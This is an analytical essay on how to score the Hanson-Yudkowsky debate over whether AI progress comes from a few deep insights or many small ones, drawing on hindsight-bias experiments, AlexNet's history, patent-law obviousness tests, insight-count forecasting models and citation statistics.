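# What Counts as a Deep Insight When AI Progress Is Scored in Retrospect

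## The claim being scored and why reviewers disagree

Forecasters have long disagreed about where progress in artificial intelligence comes from. Some expect most of it to come from a handful of deep ideas about how thinking works, while others look to accumulated knowledge, thousands of small improvements and cheaper computers. The best-known debate between these views ran from 2008 to 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the first view, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the second. They argued on a shared blog, once in front of an audience, and in later essays, and both made predictions. Enough has happened since for other people to score those predictions, but the scores conflict, even among people who agree about nearly all the facts.

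The claim, in brief, is that a small number of insights will take AI from below human level to above it. An insight here is an idea about how to build or train AI that people can state briefly and reuse. Nobody specified how large an insight must be to count as "deep", which causes much of the disagreement among reviewers.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson predicted

Both men cared about the number of insights because it bears on the possibility of "foom," their term for a single AI project improving itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind within weeks. A small team might manage this if only a few big ideas separate weak AI from strong and it finds them first, but it has little hope if the gap consists of a great many details that it must work out alone.

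*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their writings. In a December 2008 entry, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, meaning the general design of a mind, and that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights." His prime example was the Bayes net, a diagram of which things influence which. A program can use it to calculate how evidence about one thing should change the probabilities of the others.

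At the live debate in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, Yudkowsky put a number on the claim. He estimated that the field needed "probably about ten more insights" the size of the insight into causality in Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. He ruled out one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. A few minutes later, Hanson objected that a machine in a basement would need a whole series of powerful design ideas to overtake everybody else, and Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two".

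Yudkowsky's figures can be reconciled, since he was estimating two different things. He guessed that people would need ten insights to build a mind at all, and that one or two would let such a mind outpace its rivals. But reviewers who quote only one figure are scoring a different prediction from those who quote only the other, and Yudkowsky himself described the estimate as intuitive and hard to quantify.

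Yudkowsky had defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Hanson accepted that definition in 2008 but pointed out that the range varies enormously. He guessed that breadth roughly follows a power law, with a few insights helping with a great many problems and most helping with only a handful. In a power law, each tenfold increase in size makes an item rarer by the same factor. If that factor is a hundred, insights ten times as broad are a hundred times as rare, and as a group they contribute a tenth as much. If the factor is only five, the broader group contributes twice as much as the narrower one. So knowing that breadth follows a power law isn't enough to tell whether broad or narrow insights contribute more in total. Hanson took a position on this in 2011, when he cited the economic literature on innovation for the view that "most value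 comes from many small innovations".

He also wrote that the abilities of future machines "will come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources", which he thought would matter more than design. Content is the accumulated knowledge and detail that a general design uses. At Jane Street he compared a mind to New York. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, with the roads and pipes in the right places, he said, but hardly anyone would move there, because a city is made good by the mass of people already in it doing specific things.

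Yudkowsky's and Hanson's positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. Both accepted at the outset that people might build AI by hand from "a few big and lots of little insights", but they disagreed about how much each kind would contribute. They also hadn't settled their vocabulary. When Yudkowsky described a head vastly more powerful than a human one, Hanson remarked that he would call most of the difference content where Yudkowsky might call it architecture, and that a million little pieces of architecture are more or less content anyway.

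### What goes into a trained model

Reviewers mostly score the claim against today's language models, which neither man had in mind. A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. Its architecture determines which operations the calculation uses, in what order, and which results feed into which operations. Most language models since 2017 have used the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published that year. It lets the calculation at each point in a text draw directly on every earlier point.

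The architecture leaves billions of numbers, the model's parameters, to be set by training. The training program runs the model over a large body of text, the training data, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

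Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a transformer, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Producing text with a finished model takes far fewer operations than training it did.

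A developer who wants a lower loss can therefore use more compute, collect more or better text, or change the design. Compute resembles Hanson's computational resources, and design resembles Yudkowsky's architecture. Training text resembles content, though in 2008 Hanson was thinking of facts that people enter by hand.

### A clear verdict on compute and an unclear one on insights

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the most careful attempt to score the debate, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) searched the collected volume for predictions on which strong evidence had since come in. 1a3orn imagines one person who believed Hanson in 2008 and another who believed Yudkowsky, and asks which of them would have been more surprised by the following years. That person's side loses. 1a3orn assigned no probabilities, but the test is an informal version of what statisticians call a likelihood ratio. If what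 happened had a 5 per cent chance under one view and a 40 per cent chance under the other, the evidence favours the second view by eight to one.

The rule is useful when no claim has been strictly refuted. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. The company behind Cyc still had customers in 2023, and one could insist that the project might yet succeed. 1a3orn still gave the point to Yudkowsky, because developments in the intervening years would have kept surprising a believer in Cyc.

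1a3orn scored the claim that algorithms matter much more than compute clearly in Hanson's favor. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. Most people date the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. In 1a3orn's account, AlexNet was important because its makers wrote it to run on graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network than they otherwise could have. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, which is a factor of about 65,000 over the eight years. Hanson had written that successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", so someone who believed him would not have been surprised by what happened in those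 years.

In the comments under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader objected that a laptop can run a good language model once someone else has trained it, so thinking may take little compute and only the search for the right program may take a lot. 1a3orn answered that the models that fit on a laptop were much weaker than the large ones and no longer learned anything. That seems a sufficient answer, since Yudkowsky's estimate was for a human-level mind on hardware fifteen years older. Still, the evidence supports a narrower claim than its heading. It shows that algorithms achieved very little without a great deal of compute, but it doesn't settle whether compute mattered *more*. 1a3orn conceded that for companies that already had plenty of compute, the right algorithms and data were probably the bigger obstacle by 2023.

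1a3orn put the number of insights among the predictions that are harder to call, but thought it favours Hanson if read as a claim about the work people must do to reach advanced AI. 1a3orn cited an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. This is weak evidence, because two of those hundred changes could account for most of the gain. A commenter disagreed with 1a3orn, attributing the improvement mainly to more compute and engineering on top of the transformer, a very simple idea. The commenter expected a simple program to match GPT-4 before long with at most two new insights.

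But "few insights" can also mean that the finished system will have a simple design. 1a3orn sided with Yudkowsky on that reading but doubted that the text supports it. A few principles can explain how to steer a rocket, even though rockets are complicated machines. Yudkowsky has since said that GPT-3 supported his view, and that it was less complex and more general than even he had argued for. 1a3orn searched the volume for the passage Yudkowsky seemed to be recalling, an argument about humans having no "Car Design Cortex", but couldn't find it.

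### Two readers of the same decade

A year earlier, two people who both knew the material well had disagreed in the same way. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster was mixed at best and leaned towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, replied in a comment that he was amazed anyone could look at ten years of deep learning and see a strong vindication of Hanson.

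Gwern argued from what the successful systems look like. Their architectures are generic and can be written in a few dozen lines of code. Small differences between similar programs produce large differences in ability, and one large model takes over whole fields that used to have their own methods. Hanson had expected many specialised modules.

Garfinkel, who posts on the forum as bmg, conceded much of this in his reply. He agreed that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on modules, but he still thought Hanson's broad view, which centred on compute and content, had come closer to the truth. He found it hard to defend the idea that a team with mid-2000s computers could go into a basement with some deep new insights and come out with a machine able to take over the world.

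Gwern and Garfinkel hardly disagree about the facts. Gwern was asking what kind of thing the decade produced, and Garfinkel was asking what people had to put in to produce it. The weakness in Gwern's version is that he listed enormous increases in compute among the things to expect if Yudkowsky was right, which is hard to reconcile with a human-level mind running on a 1996 desktop. Garfinkel's version also has a gap, because a prediction can be wrong about AI being built in a basement and still be right about the number of ideas needed.

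### Four readings of "few insights"

When the commenter pressed the point about GPT-4, 1a3orn admitted to some confusion, suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky had been confused too, and offered four possible interpretations of their disagreement, each of which leads to a different verdict.

The question may be whether improvements in AI are incremental. Hanson would say yes and Yudkowsky possibly no. 1a3orn called the question ambiguous unless "incremental" is defined, and the transformer is a good example of why. Translation programs had already added its central device, attention, to an older design, and the Google team removed the older design and kept attention. That was a modest change to the design, but it was one of the largest steps in the field if judged by its consequences.

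Or the question may be whether the improvements come from many people, spread over many places and years. On this question, 1a3orn thought Hanson was well ahead. The transformer paper alone has eight authors, and they built on work done elsewhere. This counts heavily against the idea of a lone team in a basement, which Hanson most wanted to attack, but it barely affects Yudkowsky's number, because ten insights could just as well come from ten laboratories over thirty years.

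If the question is whether AI in its final form has an elegant architecture, Yudkowsky has the advantage. 1a3orn was unhappy with the word "elegant", and Google's report on its PaLM 2 language model shows why the word is difficult to apply. The report credits more people for the data than for the architecture, and still more for the infrastructure. The core of such a system may fit on a page, but whether the whole system is elegant depends on whether the data and training infrastructure count as part of it.

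Finally, the dispute may be about foresight, meaning whether people know when they are making a significant improvement and can tell a deep insight from a clever hack at the time as well as afterwards. Yudkowsky seemed to think they can, and Hanson seemed to doubt it. 1a3orn declined to award the point because he suspected that the answer varies by technology and that people often don't know. The question matters because Yudkowsky's institute hoped in those years to build a self-improving AI itself, and a small group can only set out to collect the deep insights if it can tell which ones they are.

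## Why breakthroughs look small afterwards

Reviewers have to recognise a deep insight years after it arrives, when it tends to look smaller. Knowing that an idea worked makes it seem more predictable than it was. Its parts usually existed already, so it can be broken into steps that nobody would call deep. Once everybody uses it, it also drops out of the comparisons used to measure progress. These effects bias the score towards Hanson, although stories about lone inventors bias it the other way.

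### Knowing the outcome

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and Fischhoff gave each group a different one.

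Students who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21 to 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over six runs with four different events. In every one, readers who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than readers who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

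Learning how a war ended also tells you something about the two armies, which could justify those answers. So Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher. Another 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the ending had answered, and knowing an ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. A reviewer has a similar task when judging how surprising AlexNet was to researchers at the time.

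Living through events does little to prevent hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more people multiplied its odds after learning that it had happened. If the same holds for inventions, hindsight makes people underrate the really surprising ideas most, which are the ones Yudkowsky's claim is about.

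The bias is probably real, but its size is less certain. In 1991 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham pooled more than 120 studies of it and found a small average effect. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's public atlas of replications, lists mixed results from attempts to repeat the original experiment. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but two later attempts, in 2024 and 2025, failed. Because many other designs have produced the effect, these failures are a better reason to doubt the 10.8-point figure than the bias itself.

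### What was new in AlexNet

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces a passage in which Hanson cites, with approval, the lore among older AI researchers that new architectural concepts are "almost always some sort of rearranging of older architectural concepts". AlexNet is a good test of this claim. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

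Nearly everything in it had a history:

| Component | Before AlexNet | What the Toronto team added |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns all over an image | In use for reading handwritten digits since 1989 | A much larger network, with 60 million parameters |
| Backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each parameter | Well known since 1986 | Nothing |
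| Rectified linear units, which pass on positive signals and turn negative ones into zero | In use in several groups by 2010 | A test in which a small network learned six times faster with them |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't simply memorise its examples | Described by Hinton's group earlier in 2012 | Its use in the network's two largest layers |
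| Training on graphics chips | In use for neural networks for several years | Faster code, and a way to split one network across two chips |
| 1.2 million labelled photographs | Supplied by the contest's organisers | Nothing |

That leaves some very good code, a larger network and the combination itself. A reader can go through the whole list item by item without finding the breakthrough. The team also measured the effect of a few smaller choices. Using a bigger network spread over two chips, instead of a smaller one on a single chip, cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Rescaling signals cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring regions cut it by 0.3. Other researchers soon dropped the rescaling because it did nothing for their deeper networks.

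AlexNet beat the runner-up by eleven points, even though tests of its individual components found only small gains. Small gains can add up to a large one. Each test changed one component and left the rest of the network in place, so it showed what that component added to a network that already worked. The tests don't explain why AlexNet worked so much better than its rivals.

1a3orn nevertheless ranked the code for graphics chips first on the list, above any particular algorithm, because it made the larger network possible. Convolutional networks had been around for decades, so this is a good argument against crediting the architecture. It is a weaker argument for crediting the code alone, because a network that size would have memorised its examples without dropout and would have had too little to learn from without the photographs. The idea "train neural networks on graphics chips" is short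 and reusable, so it qualifies as an insight, but other groups already had it. The Toronto team's contribution was an unusually good implementation, which is closer to Hanson's mass of details.

The list of precursors is also partly a product of hindsight. Fischhoff asked his students to rate how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. Anyone who lists AlexNet's precursors selects facts in the same way, keeping the techniques that led to it and leaving out the rest.

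In 2011, ideas that were later dropped also looked important. The celebrated way to train a deep network began with unsupervised pre-training, where the network first learns from unlabeled data. The Toronto team that built AlexNet left this step out to keep its experiments simple, but wrote that it expected pre-training would help. Within a few years, most image recognition researchers had stopped using it. So a researcher in 2011 had all the right parts, but also many wrong ones and no reliable way to tell them apart. Choosing among them was part of the achievement, which a list of precursors doesn't show.

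### Becoming the standard of comparison

Hanson also observed, in a passage 1a3orn quotes, that almost every new technology starts out in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then converges on a configuration that later seems obvious. He recommended looking back at might-have-beens such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail. His point was about standardisation, and 1a3orn scored it in his favour because AI did converge on neural networks and then largely on the transformer. Such convergence also explains how an idea can disappear from the record of progress.

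After 2012, the winners of the ImageNet contest all used convolutional networks, and by 2015 the best error rate was below 4 per cent. Researchers compared each new network with earlier ones that also had convolutional layers and had also been trained on graphics chips, so neither feature could contribute to the measured difference. Anyone who adds up the gains reported between 2013 and 2015 will find gains from deeper networks and better-designed layers, but none from the ideas that made those networks possible. The same thing happens now when researchers test a change to a language model, because the models they compare are usually all transformers.

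The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process in citations, which he called obliteration by incorporation. An idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source, and eventually without knowing what the source was.

A reviewer who looks only at recent improvements over the current standard will therefore see a stream of small ones, however big the underlying ideas are. But Hanson also pointed out that network effects lock in popular approaches, so an approach's popularity doesn't prove that it was a great advance over the alternatives.

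### How patent courts judge obviousness

Courts have to deal with this problem in patent cases. Since 1952, American law has denied a patent to any invention that would have been obvious, when it was made, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Judges and jurors have to decide this after they have seen the invention.

Even the Supreme Court had trouble avoiding hindsight in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), an opinion that warns against it. The Court considered a plough whose inventor had rearranged the parts around the shank, the bar that holds the blade. The inventor's lawyers argued that the new arrangement worked better because the shank could flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a skilled person who knew about the advantage of free flexing would immediately see what to do. This reply assumed knowledge of the very advantage that the lawyers said the inventor had discovered.

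The legal scholar Gregory Mandel measured hindsight bias in mock jurors. For *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), he took two inventions from real lawsuits and described the existing technology and the problem to be solved. One problem was how to teach baseball pitches without a personal coach. Among participants who weren't told the solution, 24 per cent thought that one would have been obvious, compared with 76 per cent of those who were told that the inventor had marked the finger positions on the ball. The other problem was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste. The figures were 23 per cent for participants who weren't told the solution and 59 per cent for those who were told that the inventor had mixed salt into the plastic.

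Warnings about hindsight, based on model jury instructions, made no difference. Having participants decide together as a jury did not help either, according to Peter Zura's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), a lawyer's summary of the study. Participants who called an invention obvious in hindsight were also more confident than those who judged without knowing the invention.

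A second experiment, reported in Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II*, is closer to the AlexNet case because it dealt with combinations of known parts. Under the suggestion test, a rule developed by American patent courts, such a combination was obvious only if something in earlier work, or in the problem itself, would have prompted a skilled person to put the parts together. Zura's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) reports that knowing the invention raised the share of "obvious" verdicts from 42 to 71 per cent where earlier work contained no such suggestion, and from 49 to 85 per cent where it did. Instructing the mock jurors in the suggestion test didn't reduce the effect.

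Some patent scholars doubt that these differences are all bias. In the first experiment, participants without the answer judged whether *a* solution was obvious, while the others judged whether *this* solution was. The two groups therefore answered different questions, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. Laypeople may also overestimate how hard a technical problem is, in which case seeing the solution could bring them closer to what an expert would have thought. This objection applies less to reviewers of AI, many of whom know the field well.

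Mandel proposed splitting the decision so that people judge how hard the problem was before they learn what the inventor did. Nobody can do that with AlexNet now, so the nearest substitute is to look for judgements that people wrote down before it appeared.

### What evidence from the time can show

Courts also look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is obvious. In 1897 a federal appeals court upheld a patent on a new bearing for sewing machines, though the judges admitted that the invention now seemed very simple. The manufacturers' many skilled mechanics had failed to think of it for twenty years, and one company went on to build it into more than nine million machines.

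The usual evidence that an invention wasn't obvious is a long-felt need, the failure of others to meet it, and results that experts didn't expect. Courts also accept commercial success, although it can come from good marketing. Mandel surveyed eighteen months of reported cases and found evidence of commercial success in 33 per cent and evidence that others had failed in only 12 per cent. His mock jurors remained biased even when they saw such evidence. It is therefore useful only to a reviewer who lets it override the feeling that the invention was obvious.

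The failure of others is easier to document in AI than in most fields, because the losing scores in public contests are on record. The best error rate on ImageNet was about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011, and AlexNet's closest rival was still at 26 per cent in 2012. Capable teams with the same photographs and the same goal had nearly stopped making progress, which is good evidence that AlexNet wasn't obvious to the people best placed to think of it.

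Long-felt need is harder to apply to AI. The mechanics in the sewing-machine case had the metal and the tools for all twenty years. An AI researcher in 1995 had convolutional networks but lacked the chips and photographs to train them well, so the failures of the 1990s may show only that those ingredients were missing. It seems fairer to count from when they became available. Convenient tools for programming graphics chips appeared in 2007 and the ImageNet photographs in 2009, about three years before AlexNet. The transformer also came about three years after translation researchers began using attention. Both waits were short compared with the sewing machine's, which is some evidence against the view that either idea was very hard to find.

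Unexpected results are the best evidence of a deep insight when someone recorded their expectations beforehand, as the Toronto team did about pre-training. Forecasts, referees' reports and grant reviews can all provide such a record. However, extra compute can surprise people as much as a new idea can, and some ideas look modest in small experiments and surprise people only years later.

In patent law, earlier work "taught away" from an invention if it would have discouraged a skilled person from trying it. The Supreme Court upheld a patent on a battery in *United States v. Adams* (1966) partly because experts had reason to think that its elements, though all well known, wouldn't work together. The concept also suits AI, since many specialists in computer vision had a similarly low opinion of neural networks in the 2000s. This suggests that the Toronto team was unusually persistent, though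 the idea it persisted with was an old one.

### Simultaneous discovery

The familiar story of AlexNet, in which three people in Toronto start the modern era of AI, instead makes the breakthrough look larger than it was. Stories like this work backwards from the winner, so they leave out the people who came close to the same result.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that nearly all famous inventions came from two or more teams working independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. In Lemley's account, Thomas Edison found a better filament for a light bulb others had already developed. Merton had reached much the same view of science half a century earlier, and he noted that the theory of multiple discovery had itself been discovered many times. He and Elinor Barber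 studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine.

Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics of backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos, David Parker and Yann LeCun each worked out versions of it before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. AlexNet also had close competition from Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland, which won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on graphics chips.

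These lists need some care because hindsight affects them too. Two devices that looked different at the time can seem like the same invention once everyone knows which feature mattered. People who collect cases of simultaneous discovery also don't sample at random.

Even at face value, evidence of simultaneous discovery reduces the importance of the inventor more than that of the idea. Calculus is no smaller an insight for having occurred to both Newton and Leibniz. But because both had it, the world would have waited less time for it if one of them had never lived, and neither could have kept it to himself for as long. The limit on secrecy matters most for foom, which depends on one project having ideas that its rivals lack.

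Merton still saw a role for talent. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that it took 30 other scientists between them to match him. A team of scientists as talented as Kelvin, working on their own, might well reach many of the insights early, but Merton's evidence suggests that somebody else would usually be close behind on each one.

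## Counting insights with lists and citations

A reviewer who distrusts impressions of any single idea can try counting many ideas instead. In 2018 the Median Group listed AI insights and projected the list into the future, and Hanson proposed looking for signs of large insights in citation records. Both approaches depend on how big an insight has to be to count, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky had left open.

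### The Median Group's list

The Median Group is a non-profit that studies global catastrophic risks. It formed in early 2018 and included two former researchers from Yudkowsky's institute, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. The group listed major technical insights from the history of AI, noted who discovered each one, and built an interactive model that turned the list into a forecast. It later released a revised model.

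The group defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets machines do more without using more resources. It wanted to separate ideas from compute, but it also assumed that compute alone would never be enough. The model therefore rests on the assumption that AI needs more insights, so its output can't be evidence for that assumption.

That definition sets no minimum size, because a trick that saves one per cent of the compute also gives something for nothing. According to a review of published forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI, the group listed only discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 network design that can carry information across a long sequence. The group then fitted a straight line to the discoveries made since 1945.

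The line gives the pace of discovery, but a forecast also requires the number of insights still missing. Users of the model can enter their own guess about how much of the work is done or use a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law. To illustrate roughly with invented numbers, suppose researchers have found 80 insights at a steady one a year, and the chance that AI needs more than *x* in total is (80/*x*)^(1/4). The chance that 160 insights are enough is then 1 − (1/2)^(1/4), or about 16 per cent, and finding the other 80 would take 80 years. An even chance requires 1,280 insights in total, which would take another 1,200 years.

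The real model's output was similar to the invented case's. Epoch AI reports that the real model gave a 4 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, reaching 50 per cent only after the year 3000. The invented case, which starts in 2018, gives 3, 8 and 16 per cent for the same dates.

That remote date depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the exponent in the hypothetical example were 1 instead of 1/4, the probability would reach 50 per cent after 80 years instead of 1,200, even with the same list of insights. Epoch AI also questioned the assumption that insights accumulate at a constant rate, since discovery could slow down if researchers found the easy insights first, or speed up as more people join the search. When eight of its staff assigned weights to five forecasting models, the insight model received 3 per cent on average, and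 two staff members gave it zero.

### Splitting and merging entries

The LSTM shows how arbitrary the count can be. The 1997 design combined a memory cell with gates that control what enters and leaves it, and a forget gate followed a couple of years later. A historian could list these as one entry, two or three. The LSTM might even share a single entry with the very deep image networks of 2015, which used a related trick of letting signals pass through many layers almost unchanged.

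If the compiler of the invented list splits every entry in two, the list grows to 160 insights, arriving at two a year. The forecast stays the same because doubling the list still takes 80 years. So this kind of model gives the same date whether AI needs a dozen grand ideas or a thousand modest ones, which is what Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about.

Uneven splitting does change the forecast. People remember recent work in more detail, so a compiler might split only the entries from the last 20 years. The list would then have 100 entries and a recent pace of two a year. Projecting that pace would raise the chance by 2100 from 16 to 22 per cent and shorten the time to an even chance from 1,200 years to 750, although nothing about AI has changed.

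Counting insights wouldn't distinguish Yudkowsky's position from Hanson's, even if everybody agreed on which ones to list. Suppose ten ideas together make training a thousand times as efficient. Two of them might contribute a factor of ten each and the other eight about 1.33 each, as Yudkowsky might expect, or each might double efficiency, which is closer to Hanson's picture. The list has ten entries in both cases, so a reviewer has to weight each entry to tell them apart. One possible weight is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one.

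Weighting the insights still wouldn't account for small innovations, because the list excludes anything less significant than the LSTM. If Hanson is right, most of the progress came from the work the group deliberately left out. Excluding it was sensible for a list of major insights, but it means even a perfect version of the list couldn't show what share of progress those insights account for.

### One AlphaGo Zero or two

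The issue is what Hanson calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in October 2017, was one such large advance. It learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky stressed how fast it had improved without relying on anything people had learned about Go, and said the case looked much more like his hypothesis than Hanson's.

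In a March 2018 blog post, Hanson repeated his reply. He argued that one large advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how such advances are distributed, just as one unusually large earthquake shouldn't much change the estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Some made-up numbers show how much stronger the evidence from two large advances is than the evidence from one. Suppose an advance this large comes along once in 20 years on average if Hanson is right, and once in five if Yudkowsky is. The chance of at least one in a given decade is then 39 per cent on Hanson's view and 86 per cent on Yudkowsky's, so seeing one favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. The chances of at least two are 9 and 59 per cent, which favours him by more than six to one. Hanson was right that a single case is weak evidence, but it is still some evidence. His rule requires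 people to agree on what counts as a second lump. Yudkowsky's supporters could nominate GPT-3, for example, and Hanson's could attribute it to compute.

Yudkowsky had also asked, on Sam Harris's podcast, what could change Hanson's mind short of the world actually ending. Hanson answered with a test that anyone could run on existing data. He reasoned that bigger advances gain more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. He didn't expect them to be much more concentrated than in most fields through history.

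### Do all fields share one citation curve?

Hanson's test compares concentration with a normal level, which he took from a finding in *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), a study of 14 fields. Raw citation counts differ so much between fields that an article with 100 citations was about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. The study therefore divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year. An aerospace article with 20 citations then scores 3.5, while a developmental biology article with 100 scores only 2.6, because biologists cite much more.

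After this rescaling, the scores in all the fields followed nearly the same lognormal curve, which means that their logarithms formed a bell curve, with a variance of 1.3. On such a curve, the most-cited 10 per cent of articles collect about 44 per cent of all citations, and the top 1 per cent collect about 12 per cent. The one computing category in the sample, "Computer Science, Cybernetics", also had a variance of 1.3.

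Those shares already look fairly lumpy. *Lumpiness*, an entry on Issa Rice's wiki, questions Hanson's test for this reason and suggests that the argument for foom might need only the ordinary amount of lumpiness. But Hanson is comparing AI with other fields. If most fields have this curve and a single team rarely gets far ahead of the others, anyone who expects that to happen in AI needs a reason to think AI is different.

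The curve turned out to be less universal than Hanson supposed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked it on about 750,000 publications in 184 fields. They found the score that put a publication in the top tenth overall, then calculated the share of each field's publications that reached it. If all fields followed the same curve, that share should be close to 10 per cent in each, and chance alone would put about 13 fields below 9 or above 11 per cent. They found 55 fields outside that range. Crystallography had 7 per cent and the materials science of paper and wood had 14. Fields that were high in 1999 had mostly been high in 1994 too, so the differences weren't just noise.

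Waltman and his co-authors suggested that impact may really be more concentrated in some fields than in others. That would help Hanson, whose test works only if citations reflect such differences. But the three most skewed fields were paper and wood, petroleum engineering, and aerospace engineering, none of which is famous for sudden breakthroughs. Researchers in all three cite little, and about two-thirds of the petroleum and aerospace publications had no citations after ten years. When Waltman and his colleagues left out uncited publications, only 23 of 176 fields were outside the range, against 14 expected by chance. Much of the variation seems to reflect how often people in a field cite anything at all.

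Citation patterns also depend on how long papers have been out. Yun, Ahn and Lee (2018), in *On the Heterogeneous Distributions in Paper Citations*, found that yearly citations followed a lognormal pattern in every discipline, except in the first year after publication. In Waltman and colleagues' data, fields differed much more after three years of citations than after ten. Hanson had suggested that people could test just the last five years of machine learning, but many of those papers would have been too new to judge by citations.

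### Citations in machine learning

The computing category that matched the common curve is weak evidence about machine learning, because it contained 704 journal articles from 1999 and machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) compares journal and conference papers and finds a heavier extreme tail among conference papers, owing to a single paper with 2,707 citations. One exceptional case decides the answer, as in the dispute over AlphaGo Zero.

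Some later studies tend to support Yudkowsky's view. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) tracks citations at leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. Citations at the International Conference on Learning Representations had an exceptionally long upper tail from 2014 to 2017, just before Hanson wrote, and the tail shrank after 2020. The 2015 conference included the paper that introduced the attention mechanism to translation programs and the paper on Adam, which became a standard method for adjusting a network's parameters. Some of the shrinkage may be because newer papers have had less time to gather citations.

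In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the five most-cited papers dominate both machine learning and computer vision. The transformer paper has more than 20,000 citations in that study's data, and the leading papers in computer vision average 8,000. These comparisons are all within AI, so they don't answer Hanson's question of whether AI differs from chemistry or medicine.

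*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers papers from across the sciences. About 20 per cent of the AI papers received 80 per cent of the citations, and citations were more unequal among AI papers than among others in every field examined. On the citation curve from Radicchi and colleagues, the top fifth of articles would get about 62 per cent, though they excluded uncited articles and compared only articles of the same field and year. The larger problem is that the AI papers come from scientists who use AI in their own subjects, so a few popular applications could produce the same concentration even if AI methods improved in small steps.

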